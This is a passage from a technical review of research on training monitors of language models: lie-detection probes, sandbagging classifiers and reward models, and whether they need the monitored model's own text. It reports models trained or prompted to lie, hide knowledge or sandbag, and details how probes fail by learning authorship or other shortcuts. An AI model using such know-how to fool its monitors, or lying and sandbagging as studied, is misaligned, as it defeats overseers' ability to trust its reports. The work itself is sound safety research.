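- The facts probe, a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It trains on fixed factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive.
- The follow-up probe. It trains on the model's own true and false answers, and reads the activations as the model replies to "did you lie?"
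- The unrelated-questions classifier. After an answer, it uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions on other subjects.

The table shows the median results on lies that a prompt had brought about and on the organisms' lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
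| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on the trained lies. The two probes both had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked the answers about equally well. The follow-up probe, the only one of the two trained on the model's own answers, seems to do better on balanced accuracy, but most of that difference must come from where the probes' thresholds fell.

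The follow-up probe did better than the facts probe in a control experiment where a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, and the facts probe had 0.68. However, the two designs differ in more than who wrote their training text, since only one involves asking the model a question.

Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for the original facts probe. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73% of deceptive role-play answers at a 1% false positive rate, down from 96%. The strong transfer from simple facts to realistic deception was therefore partly an artefact of the code, at least for this dataset.

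A fourth detector, a prompted GPT-5.5 Pro that read the organisms' written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the organisms' beliefs. They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method already detects.

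### Role-play and the shortcuts that probes learn

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid part of this problem by fixing whose beliefs count. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, whatever character it is playing. Their dataset has 8,916 answers by three models to simple factual questions. Half are honest answers given as an assistant. The other half are false answers given in the role of one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

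In this first version, a probe can separate the answers perfectly just by detecting the character prompt, so von Klinski and colleagues made a second version in which both answers follow that prompt as prefill. The false answer then obeys the instruction to play a flat-earther, while the honest one goes against it. They also wrote tests for specific shortcuts. In one, the prompt is to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe has to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets.

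The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training text | Own answers | Both answers after the character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled true and false facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus answers that disobey an instruction to be wrong | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The model's own answers, with "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Pre-written DolusChat answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

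The first two rows are the best evidence for the view. Neither probe had any of the model's own answers in its training data. The second had extra examples in which the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", say, and the true answer is "Yes". These examples break the link between being truthful and being obedient, and they brought the probe close to a perfect score on falsehoods that the model had written itself. (The second probe also trained on an extra topic, but leaving that out made almost no difference.)

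The third row shows that the model's own text didn't protect a probe from the same shortcut. Off-policy text alone doesn't explain the failures, although the second version of the test is arguably partly off-policy because the honest answers were not written in character. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt instead, the follow-up probe scored 0.99. The average over all ten probes was 0.80, compared with 0.68 after the character prompt and 0.78 on the original answers.

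These are easy falsehoods, in single sentences that clearly mean yes or no, so a score of 0.98 is little evidence of how well the probe would detect half-truths. A detector of deceptive intent might also be right not to flag a flat-earther's answer if the model is openly playing a part. Some shortcuts also remain unidentified. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe passed all three tests for specific shortcuts with scores of at least 0.99, but scored 0.17 when both answers came after the character prompt.

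### Whether a wider range helps

Adding variety is different from adding examples that break a known shortcut, and the evidence for variety is mixed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on fixed factual statements and tested them on lies in Gemma 2's own words. Each probe learned to distinguish between two instructions, such as "be honest" and "be deceptive", that came before the same statements. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. However, all the training text was off-policy, so these percentages don't show how much authorship would have mattered.

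A probe with generic instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, gave 0.797. This figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues picked the probes after seeing the test results. When Cooney and colleagues trained the facts probe on these more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

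In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), more diverse training data consistently improved the detection of scheming but had little or even a negative effect on the detection of several other kinds of failure. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes trained on fabrication, exaggeration, omission or a mixture of them, and finds that mixing them doesn't automatically make lies easier to separate from honest answers.

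Probes may generalise poorly partly because of how they use their training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a probe restricted to a few well-chosen directions in its training activations performed nearly as well as one trained on the test data itself. The training examples therefore contained a signal that transfers, but an ordinary probe gave more weight to surface features of its dataset.

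Two other studies vary the source of the text as well as the task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a model to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. Adding a second agent's attempts to the training data raised the AUROC on an unfamiliar agent from 0.795 to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 for familiar agents. On unfamiliar benchmarks, training gave no improvement. A new agent was a much smaller problem than a new kind of task, although the model was predicting success rather than honesty.

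*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) has evidence for both sides. Adding conversations from deployment and from outside vendors helped the probes detect harm in those sources, even though the mixed training set was slightly smaller than the original. Most other changes to the training conditions shifted the partial AUROC by 0.012 or less. The one exception was authorship, which made a larger difference when the probes were trained on text by DeepSeek V4.1 and tested on text by Beam, the model whose activations they read.

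### Necessary but not sufficient

Supporters of on-policy training can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that a monitor needs both the model's own text and the right kinds of misbehaviour, and that Hopkins and colleagues supplied only one of the two. A result from Natarajan and colleagues fits this reply. Probes trained on part of each test dataset, with Gemma's own answers to the same kind of prompt, had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But their training data combined the model's own text with the right kind of lie, so the result doesn't show that the model's own text was necessary. It apparently isn't necessary for detecting plain factual falsehoods, since von Klinski and colleagues reached 0.98 with prefilled text. The reply could still be correct for subtler lies.

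Noisy labels could also hide a real effect of authorship. Suppose a test set is half lies and half honest answers, and a random share ρ of each group has the wrong label. If a detector's true AUROC is A, then

measured AUROC = (1 − 2ρ)·A + ρ

If a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, the measured difference between two detectors shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Suppose that with correct labels, on-policy training would score 0.90 and off-policy training 0.80. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the measured scores are 0.70 and 0.65. With 200 test examples, each score has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so a study of that size could easily miss the difference.

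However, random errors can't be very common in Hopkins and colleagues' data. By the same formula, even a perfect detector can't score above 1 − ρ, and theirs scored 0.95 on the trained types. The 25% is the share of labels that GPT-5 changed, not the share that is still wrong.

Systematic errors are harder to notice, because a detector can learn them. If the judge labels every change of mind as a lie, a detector trained on those labels will learn to flag changes of mind, and will score well until it is tested on a different type of lie. Rewriting the examples in another author's words wouldn't change that, so on-policy and off-policy training would look equally bad.

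Uncertainty about what the model believes could even reverse the comparison. Suppose that half of the "lies" in a test are false statements the model sincerely believes. A perfect lie detector would rank the real lies above the honest answers but couldn't separate the sincere mistakes from the honest answers, so its AUROC would be 0.75. A cruder detector that flags every false statement would score 1. If on-policy training produced the first detector and training on edited references produced the second, the test would favour the edited references.

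## Whether a model's own text looks different from inside

The author of a training text can affect a probe only if the model's activations differ by author. That difference might shift the direction that marks an error, so that weights fitted to someone else's text no longer work on the model's own. Authorship might also be easier for the probe to learn than errors. If one writer produced all the bad examples and another produced all the good ones, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting the writer.

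Identifying which model wrote a text is easy even without activations. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a text classifier to tell apart replies to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each reply barely lowered accuracy.

A probe trained on a model's activations needs very few examples to distinguish human from machine text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of text through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two were linearly separable from about layer 6, and probes came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 examples. A safety probe trained on a few hundred examples therefore has enough data to learn authorship by accident.

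None of this is specific to a model's own text. Activations also differ between a contract and a recipe, and the machine text in that study came from many different models. The on-policy view depends on a stronger claim, that a model processes its own writing differently from similar writing by another model.

### Entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in how confidently a model predicts the next token. Their measure is the entropy of its probabilities,

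H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where v runs over the vocabulary. H is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. The unit is the nat, which means that the logarithm is the natural one.

The main experiment had three steps:

1. Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work.
2. Llama-3.1-70B processes all the answers, including its own. Each answer appears once as the assistant's turn, once as the user's turn and once as plain text with no chat formatting.
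3. The researchers average the entropy of Llama's predictions over the tokens of each answer.

Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest when the answers were in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama, which was not trained as an assistant, showed no such gap on the same texts.

Asvin G. and Lindsey had each of the five models process its own answers and those of the other four. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect depends on the match between the writer and the model that processes the text. If Llama's prose were simply more predictable than the other models', Qwen's entropy would also have been lowest on Llama's answers.

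The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, grew with each size class, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. Testing probes on a small model could therefore miss a problem that appears in a large one. The gap looks much bigger in comparisons with ordinary web text, where the median was 0.02 nats on Llama's own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but web pages also differ from chat replies in format and subject.

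OLMo-3-32B has public checkpoints from each stage of its training, which makes it possible to see when the gap appears:

| Training stage | Entropy on OLMo's own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower in all three formats |
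| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower in all three, by a wider margin |

The second and third stages are both off-policy methods, so a model doesn't have to train on its own writing to develop the gap.

The model's role also matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama write in eight personas and then process each text under each persona. Entropy was lower when the writing and processing personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. This is another drawback of deleting a role from the prompt before computing activations on elicited text.

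### Input surprise and the directions that track it

Part of the gap comes from surprise, the −log p of the latest token. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy. Suppose it gives one token 90% and another 10%. The entropy and the average surprise of its own samples are then both 0.33 nats. If a writer uses the less likely token half the time, the average surprise rises to 1.20 nats.

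To measure what a surprising token does to the next prediction, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context with entropy H, appended tokens of varying surprise S and recorded the new entropy H′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar for the chat model at the start of a reply and for both the chat and base models on web text. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Adding the activation pattern for high surprise to the model's hidden states raised its entropy, and adding the pattern for low surprise reduced it, so surprise is a cause of the change in entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not have a full explanation of the mechanism.

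Their result on directions matters more for a probe. They sorted hidden states from one layer into bins by surprise, averaged each bin and subtracted the overall average. The resulting points show which way the activations move as surprise rises. They did the same for entropy and its running averages.

These directions in the base model on web text were close to orthogonal to those in the chat model on its own replies. That comparison changes the model, the format and the author together, so Asvin G. and Lindsey added a control in which the same chat model processed conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by itself or by Qwen-2.5-3B. The directions for its own text and for Qwen's text were still nearly orthogonal.

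This would make any probe that relies on surprise much less accurate. A probe that had learned to flag surprising tokens in edited references would miss the model's less surprising mistakes and wrongly treat higher surprise as a sign of error.

The control probably changed the quality of the text as well as its author, because the swapped replies came from a model less than a twentieth of Llama's size. The paper's figures for the original comparison with the base model are also inconsistent. The cosines between matching directions are near zero in the main text and between −0.06 and −0.38 in an appendix, though the directions don't line up in either case.

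None of this shows that the directions for error or deception also rotate. Surprise and entropy are defined by the model's own predictions, so they are the quantities a change of author is most likely to affect. There is good evidence against a large rotation for plain factual falsehoods. The best probe from von Klinski and colleagues was trained on prefilled text and scored 0.98 on falsehoods in Llama's own words, which would be impossible if the direction had turned by 90 degrees.

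A smaller rotation is still possible. The separation between good and bad text shrinks with the cosine of the angle, so a 60-degree rotation would halve it, the same effect as errors half the size. A 20-degree rotation would lower an AUROC of 0.96 by only about 0.01. Repeating the swapped-reply control with true and false statements would show how large the angle is.

### Prefills and stored plans

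A model's entropy after its own words can also rise when the question changes. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over 50 attempts, the chat model chose from a narrower range of foods than the base model, as if it had settled on a topic before writing the first word. They then prefilled the reply with "Haggis is", which Llama had written itself when asked to describe haggis.

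After the open question, this opening conflicts with whatever food Llama would have picked. The chat model's entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher than when the same opening followed the request to describe haggis. The same was true for sports, inventions and the other five subjects tested. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open question, possibly because the opening narrowed a question that the model would otherwise have answered in many different ways.

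Llama can also report a prefill when asked. In another test, the system prompt gave a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of the reply. Llama had to answer the question, examine its answer and then state whether the start had been prefilled.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested what the verdict depends on by changing the model's memory of the question. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores keys and values for every token and uses them, through attention, when it processes later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", so that the memory of the question matched the haggis prefill. They left the activations of the answer unchanged.

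They tried this on the five subjects where Llama detected short prefills reliably. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01 for four subjects and 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse experiment paired an answer that Llama had written freely with a mismatched memory. For each of the eight subjects, at least one choice of timing made Llama falsely report a prefill.

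The swap worked even when made just before the verdict, so the model apparently compares the answer with the stored question only when it has to give a verdict. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change in the surprise and entropy directions, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the change had the full effect. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the surprise signal and comes from a different mechanism than the entropy gap.

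Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. Claude had to name the word that a sentence brought to mind, but a prefill made it answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to Claude's hidden states on the sentence, before the prefill, Claude called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Adding the pattern after the prefill did not have this effect, so Claude's answer depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable.

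A random word is also an easy case. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to identify the replaced turns. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.80. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the change.

Some apparent self-recognition comes from cues in the test materials. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the testing software added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of authorship, and removing them changed the results. On coding tasks, Opus 4.6 denied having written most of the successful attempts, both its own and other models'.

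The entropy gap probably matters more for an ordinary probe, which reads activations while the model responds. The explicit comparison could affect monitors that ask the model a question afterwards, such as self-assessment or a probe on the reply to "did you lie?" If a trainer prefills a lie and then asks that question, a model that can detect the prefill can truthfully say no, and the trainer would then mislabel that honest answer as a lie.

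### A detector that learned the author

One kind of lie detector has already failed because it accidentally learned to identify which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers for sandbagging that read text embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising a text. The classifiers caught 89% of the deceptive answers on a mixture of models, but only 2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 8%) when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

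The classifiers had learned to tell the models apart. They were also highly accurate at separating one model's honest answers from another's, a task on which a real lie detector should do no better than chance. The sandbagging was detectable, since another method, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent across contexts, caught 67% of it at a false positive rate of 5%. The failed classifiers didn't read the monitored model's activations, so the drop from 89% to 2% doesn't predict how far a probe's performance would fall. But Quaremba and colleagues found that activations also carry information about the author, so a probe could also learn to identify the author instead of detecting deception.

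Simple numbers show how this happens. Suppose that text by another writer moves a model's activations 4 units along one axis, and an error moves them 1 unit along a second axis. Random variation has a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. A developer has plenty of good replies from the monitored model but no bad ones, and so takes all the bad examples from another model. The average good example lies at (0, 0) and the average bad one at (4, 1). With equal numbers of each, the best linear probe is

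score = 4 · (position on author axis) + 1 · (position on error axis) − 8.5

with a flag for every score above 0. Bad examples score 17 points higher than good ones on average, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(4² + 1²), or 4.12. The AUROC is Φ(17 / (4.12·√2)) = 0.998. The probe catches 98% of bad examples and flags 2% of good ones, and a held-out test set from the same sources would confirm these figures.

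In deployment, the monitored model writes every reply. Bad replies lie at (0, 1) and score only 1 point higher than good ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. The probe catches 3% of bad replies and flags 2% of good ones. A lower threshold would catch more bad replies but add almost as many false alarms. The probe also flags 97% of correct answers written by the other model.

This design is worse than using none of the model's own text. If the other model had written the good examples too, the probe could not have used authorship to tell good examples from bad ones and would have had to learn to detect the errors.

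A probe trained on data of this kind may learn the right thing, but nothing in the data favors it over the wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either.

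In one model, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. The labels were just as ambiguous for these probes, but they happened to rank most pairs correctly.

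### What balancing removes and what remains

The remedy is to give both labels the same mix of authors. In the example, the developer could have each model write half of the good examples and half of the bad ones. The author axis is then unrelated to the label, and the best probe ignores it. Its AUROC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, both on the training text and in use. The test score is much lower than before, but the monitor works much better in use.

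Balancing doesn't help if errors themselves differ between the training text and the model's ordinary output. The table adds such differences to the example. "Rotated" means that an error in the monitored model's text moves the activations 1 unit along a third axis, at right angles to the other two.

| Who wrote the training text | Errors in the model's ordinary output | AUROC in testing | AUROC in use |
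|---|---|---|---|
| Other model wrote the bad, monitored model the good | Same as in training | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| Each wrote half of both | Same as in training | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Each wrote half of both | Half as large as in training | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Other model wrote everything | Rotated | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Each wrote half of both | Rotated | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the third row, the monitored model wrote the bad examples itself, but it did so on request, and these errors are more blatant than its natural ones. In the last two rows, the model's own errors would be necessary, because no amount of text by the other model contains the rotated direction. A probe trained on a mixture of the two learns both directions and loses some accuracy on each.

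The imbalance in real datasets can be less obvious than in the first row. Quaremba and colleagues found that the more heavily an AI had edited a text, the further it lay along the direction for machine writing. If a language model creates the bad examples by inserting errors into human references and leaves the good ones unedited, the edits may therefore mark the bad examples as machine-written.

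Lin and colleagues' study of peer reviews used data of this kind. Their detectors did about as well when Mistral or Llama inserted the errors instead of Qwen, so they probably didn't rely on Qwen's style. They may still have relied on signs of machine editing, since all three editors were language models. Having a model reword a sentence in every good review, without changing its meaning, would remove that clue. The detectors also succeeded on errors made by human reviewers, which is some evidence that they had learned more than the signs of machine editing.

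Length can also reveal the label. In a set of questions from HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, the wrong answers that ChatGPT made up on request averaged 66 characters, while the clean answers averaged 14. *Chainpoll* (2023) rejected the benchmark for this reason, reporting that 90% of the clean answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the made-up ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch 95% of the made-up answers, with a false positive rate of 10%.

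The main comparisons of reference text with a model's own text don't have the gross imbalance of the first row. In CH-Wang and colleagues' inserted sets, people had written nearly all of the text under both labels, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained each detector on truthful and deceptive answers from the same collection. A probe couldn't have done well on those training sets just by distinguishing Llama's text from other text. The losses in both experiments must come mostly from something that balancing doesn't remove, such as smaller errors, different kinds of lie or a rotated direction.

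## Whether a monitor keeps up when the model is trained further

Text is on-policy only for the exact model that wrote it. If a developer labels thousands of Llama's summaries and then trains Llama further, the summaries are now text from a different, though closely related, model. A developer who wants on-policy training data would need new labels after every update, while one who thinks another model's text is good enough could keep the old ones.

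Obeso and colleagues found that training a probe on answers from a quite different model changed the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.02, so a small update to the monitored model should do little harm to the probe. But updates accumulate, and some labels become outdated along with the text.

The best measurements come from reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The language model keeps changing while the reward model usually stays fixed, so the two can become mismatched within a single run.

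### Reweighting the old model's text

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes two responses to each prompt. People pick the better one, and a reward model learns to score it higher than the other. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits the change, but the responses still drift away from the ones that people compared.

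Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons for the updated model. Let r(u, x) be the reward model's score for response x to prompt u. For a winner x⁺ and a loser x⁻, the training loss is

ℓ = −log σ(r(u, x⁺) − r(u, x⁻))

The chance of drawing this labelled pair from the old model is

P(u) · p_old(x⁺ | u) · p_old(x⁻ | u) · P(people prefer x⁺ to x⁻)

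For the updated model, p_new replaces p_old and the other two factors stay the same. Multiplying each loss by the ratio of the two chances turns an average over old pairs into an average over new ones. The unchanged factors cancel, which leaves the importance weight

w = [p_new(x⁺ | u) / p_old(x⁺ | u)] · [p_new(x⁻ | u) / p_old(x⁻ | u)]

A monitor that judges one response at a time needs only one of the two brackets, the ratio P_deploy / P_train from the start of the report. Here a developer can compute that ratio by running both versions of the model over the text. The method can therefore reuse labels from one version of a model for the next, but not labels from reference text, because nobody knows the probability that a journalist would write a given sentence.

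If the training pairs aren't weighted, the reward model converges to the best fit for the old model's responses, however many pairs it trains on. Weighting the pairs makes it converge to the best fit for the new model's responses instead. The two fits would be the same if the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, but in practice it can't.

With limited data, the weights are a problem. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

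extra loss on new pairs ≤ 4W·ℜ + W·C·√(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

where W is the largest weight, C the largest loss, N the number of pairs, and ℜ a measure of how easily reward models of this kind fit random labels. Both terms usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so a W of 10 takes about 100 times as much data for the same guarantee.

Large weights are hard to avoid in long texts, because a text's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose that for each token the old model wrote, the updated model's probability is either 10% higher or 10% lower, with equal chances. The weight of a response of T tokens is then a product of T factors, each 1.1 or 0.9. Its average is 1, but the average of its square is ((1.21 + 0.81)/2)ᵀ, or 1.01ᵀ, so N weighted examples are roughly as informative as N/1.01ᵀ unweighted ones.

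| Tokens in the response | Median weight | Average squared weight | What 10,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 145 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 21,000 | Less than one |

At 1,000 tokens, almost all responses have negligible weight, and the result depends on whether the sample happens to include one of the few with a very large weight.

Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by flattening the weights until the pairs are almost unweighted. They cap each ratio at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight is 1.002, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.9.

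Even so, their method did well. They trained each model in rounds of 100,000 samples and refitted the reward model to the reweighted old pairs between rounds, with no new labels. The table gives the share of responses that a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, rated above the dataset's reference responses.

| Model and task | Standard training | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
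| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

But each new round also moved the starting point for the penalty, which let the model change more. In a separate test with one run per method, standard training scored 59.6%. Moving the starting point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also refits the reward model, reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Scores for the same method varied by two or three points between runs, so refitting the reward model made no clear difference at two rounds. The original reward model evidently stayed useful even after the language model had changed well beyond what the standard penalty would have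 allowed.

A toy problem in which each action is a pair of numbers better demonstrates the effect of the weights themselves. Ackermann and colleagues used the weights there without flattening them. Standard training stalled, while three rounds with reweighting came close to the best possible result. The ratios are unlikely to become very large when each action has two numbers instead of hundreds of tokens.

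A developer also has plenty of unlabelled text from the updated model. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use labelled old text and unlabelled new text to train a reward model whose internal representations of the two are hard to tell apart. They bound its error on new text by its error on old text plus a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. When the labelled text was a tidied-up version of forum posts and the new text was the raw posts, accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.70, compared with about 0.73 for training on labelled raw posts. When the labelled text was short argument fragments and the new text was whole essays, the correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for training on labelled essays. None of the tests involved a model update, but the results suggest that unlabelled text can make up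 for a change of style better than for a change of task.

### Labels that go out of date

Reweighting changes how much each old example counts but keeps its label. That works for a label like "this prefix contains an error", which depends only on the text and the facts. It doesn't work for "this prefix will end badly", because that label depends on which model writes the rest.

Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem drops a minus sign in its third step. The old model continues from there to a wrong answer 80% of the time. After more training, the model checks its work more often and reaches a wrong answer from the same prefix only 30% of the time. A monitor that still predicts an 80% chance of failure now greatly overestimates the risk. A developer could reweight the stored continuations by how likely the new model is to write them, but continuations are often long, so the weights would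 again be unstable.

Many process reward models learn the second kind of label. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a judge of the current step from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. Labels generated automatically from a model's own completions, or rollouts, train a value model, even if the developers want a judge.

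In one version, a step counts as "good" if any of eight rollouts from it reaches the right answer. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the step gets the label "bad" 43% of the time. If further training raises the success rate to 50%, this error happens only 0.4% of the time. The opposite error is also possible, since a strong model can recover from a wrong step, which then gets the label "good".

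Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels. F1 here combines the share of flawed solutions in which the process reward model finds the first error with the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The last column gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the process reward model picks one of eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Source of labels | Training examples | F1 for finding errors | Accuracy when picking answers |
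|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72B language model's verdict on each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People's verdict on each step | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels were weakest on hard problems, as expected from the calculation. On olympiad problems, the process reward model trained on rollout labels accepted only 41% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on the language model's verdicts for the same texts accepted 97%. On grade-school problems, the figures were 91% and 99%. The two methods put the first error at the same step in about 40% of the examples. A process reward model trained on only those examples found errors about as well as one trained on all of the verdicts.

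The order reverses in the last column, but the differences there are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers beat all three with 66.2%. Picking a right answer also differs from finding errors, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right result. The F1 column is therefore more relevant to a developer who wants an error detector.

In these results, the kind of label apparently mattered more than which model wrote the solutions. The best error finder trained on human-labelled solutions from another company's model, GPT-4, with less than a third of the data. Qwen models wrote the solutions for the other two rows.

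Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had earlier found the same human-labelled dataset largely ineffective for training a process reward model for PaLM 2, an early Google model. Sampling several solutions and keeping the one with the highest score was enough to exploit the reward model. They suspected this was because the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset differed from PaLM 2's, but they didn't test this. They switched to labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts, which changed both the model that wrote the solutions and the kind of label.

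The later success with Qwen makes authorship a less convincing explanation. It doesn't rule authorship out, because the Qwen process reward models started from a network specialised in mathematics. Process reward models also aren't interchangeable in practice. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best way to use extra computation on a problem depends heavily on the combination of language model and process reward model.

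Some safety monitors have labels that stay true after an update, such as "the agent has deleted the backups", while others have labels that may not, such as "this session will end in sabotage". The model in *Divergent Paths* that predicts whether an agent will succeed has labels of the second kind. This may be one reason its AUROC fell by about 0.07 on an unfamiliar agent, while a change of author affected the hallucination probes much less.

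### Old mistakes and new ones

Self-correction is a form of monitoring in which a model checks its own answer for errors and rewrites it if necessary. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that text a model wrote earlier in a training run can stop resembling what it writes later in the same run.

One method samples answers from a model, pairs each wrong answer with a right one to the same problem, and trains the model to write the right answer after the wrong one. The wrong answers all come from the model as it was before this training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of these old answers and slightly better at correcting old answers to new problems, but it got worse at correcting the answers it was now writing.

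A programming test had a similar result. After this training, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But when it had to correct its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on its first attempts to 54.3% on its second. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that training should use answers sampled from the current model.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the programs, because all of the PaLM 2 programs were faulty and more than half of Gemini's own were already correct. Gemini's second attempts fixed the program on 4.3% of problems and broke it on 6.1%. A model trained only on faulty first attempts has no practice in leaving a correct one alone, which would cause trouble whoever wrote the attempts. A model that Snell and colleagues trained to revise wrong answers had the same problem, turning about 38% of right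 answers into wrong ones.

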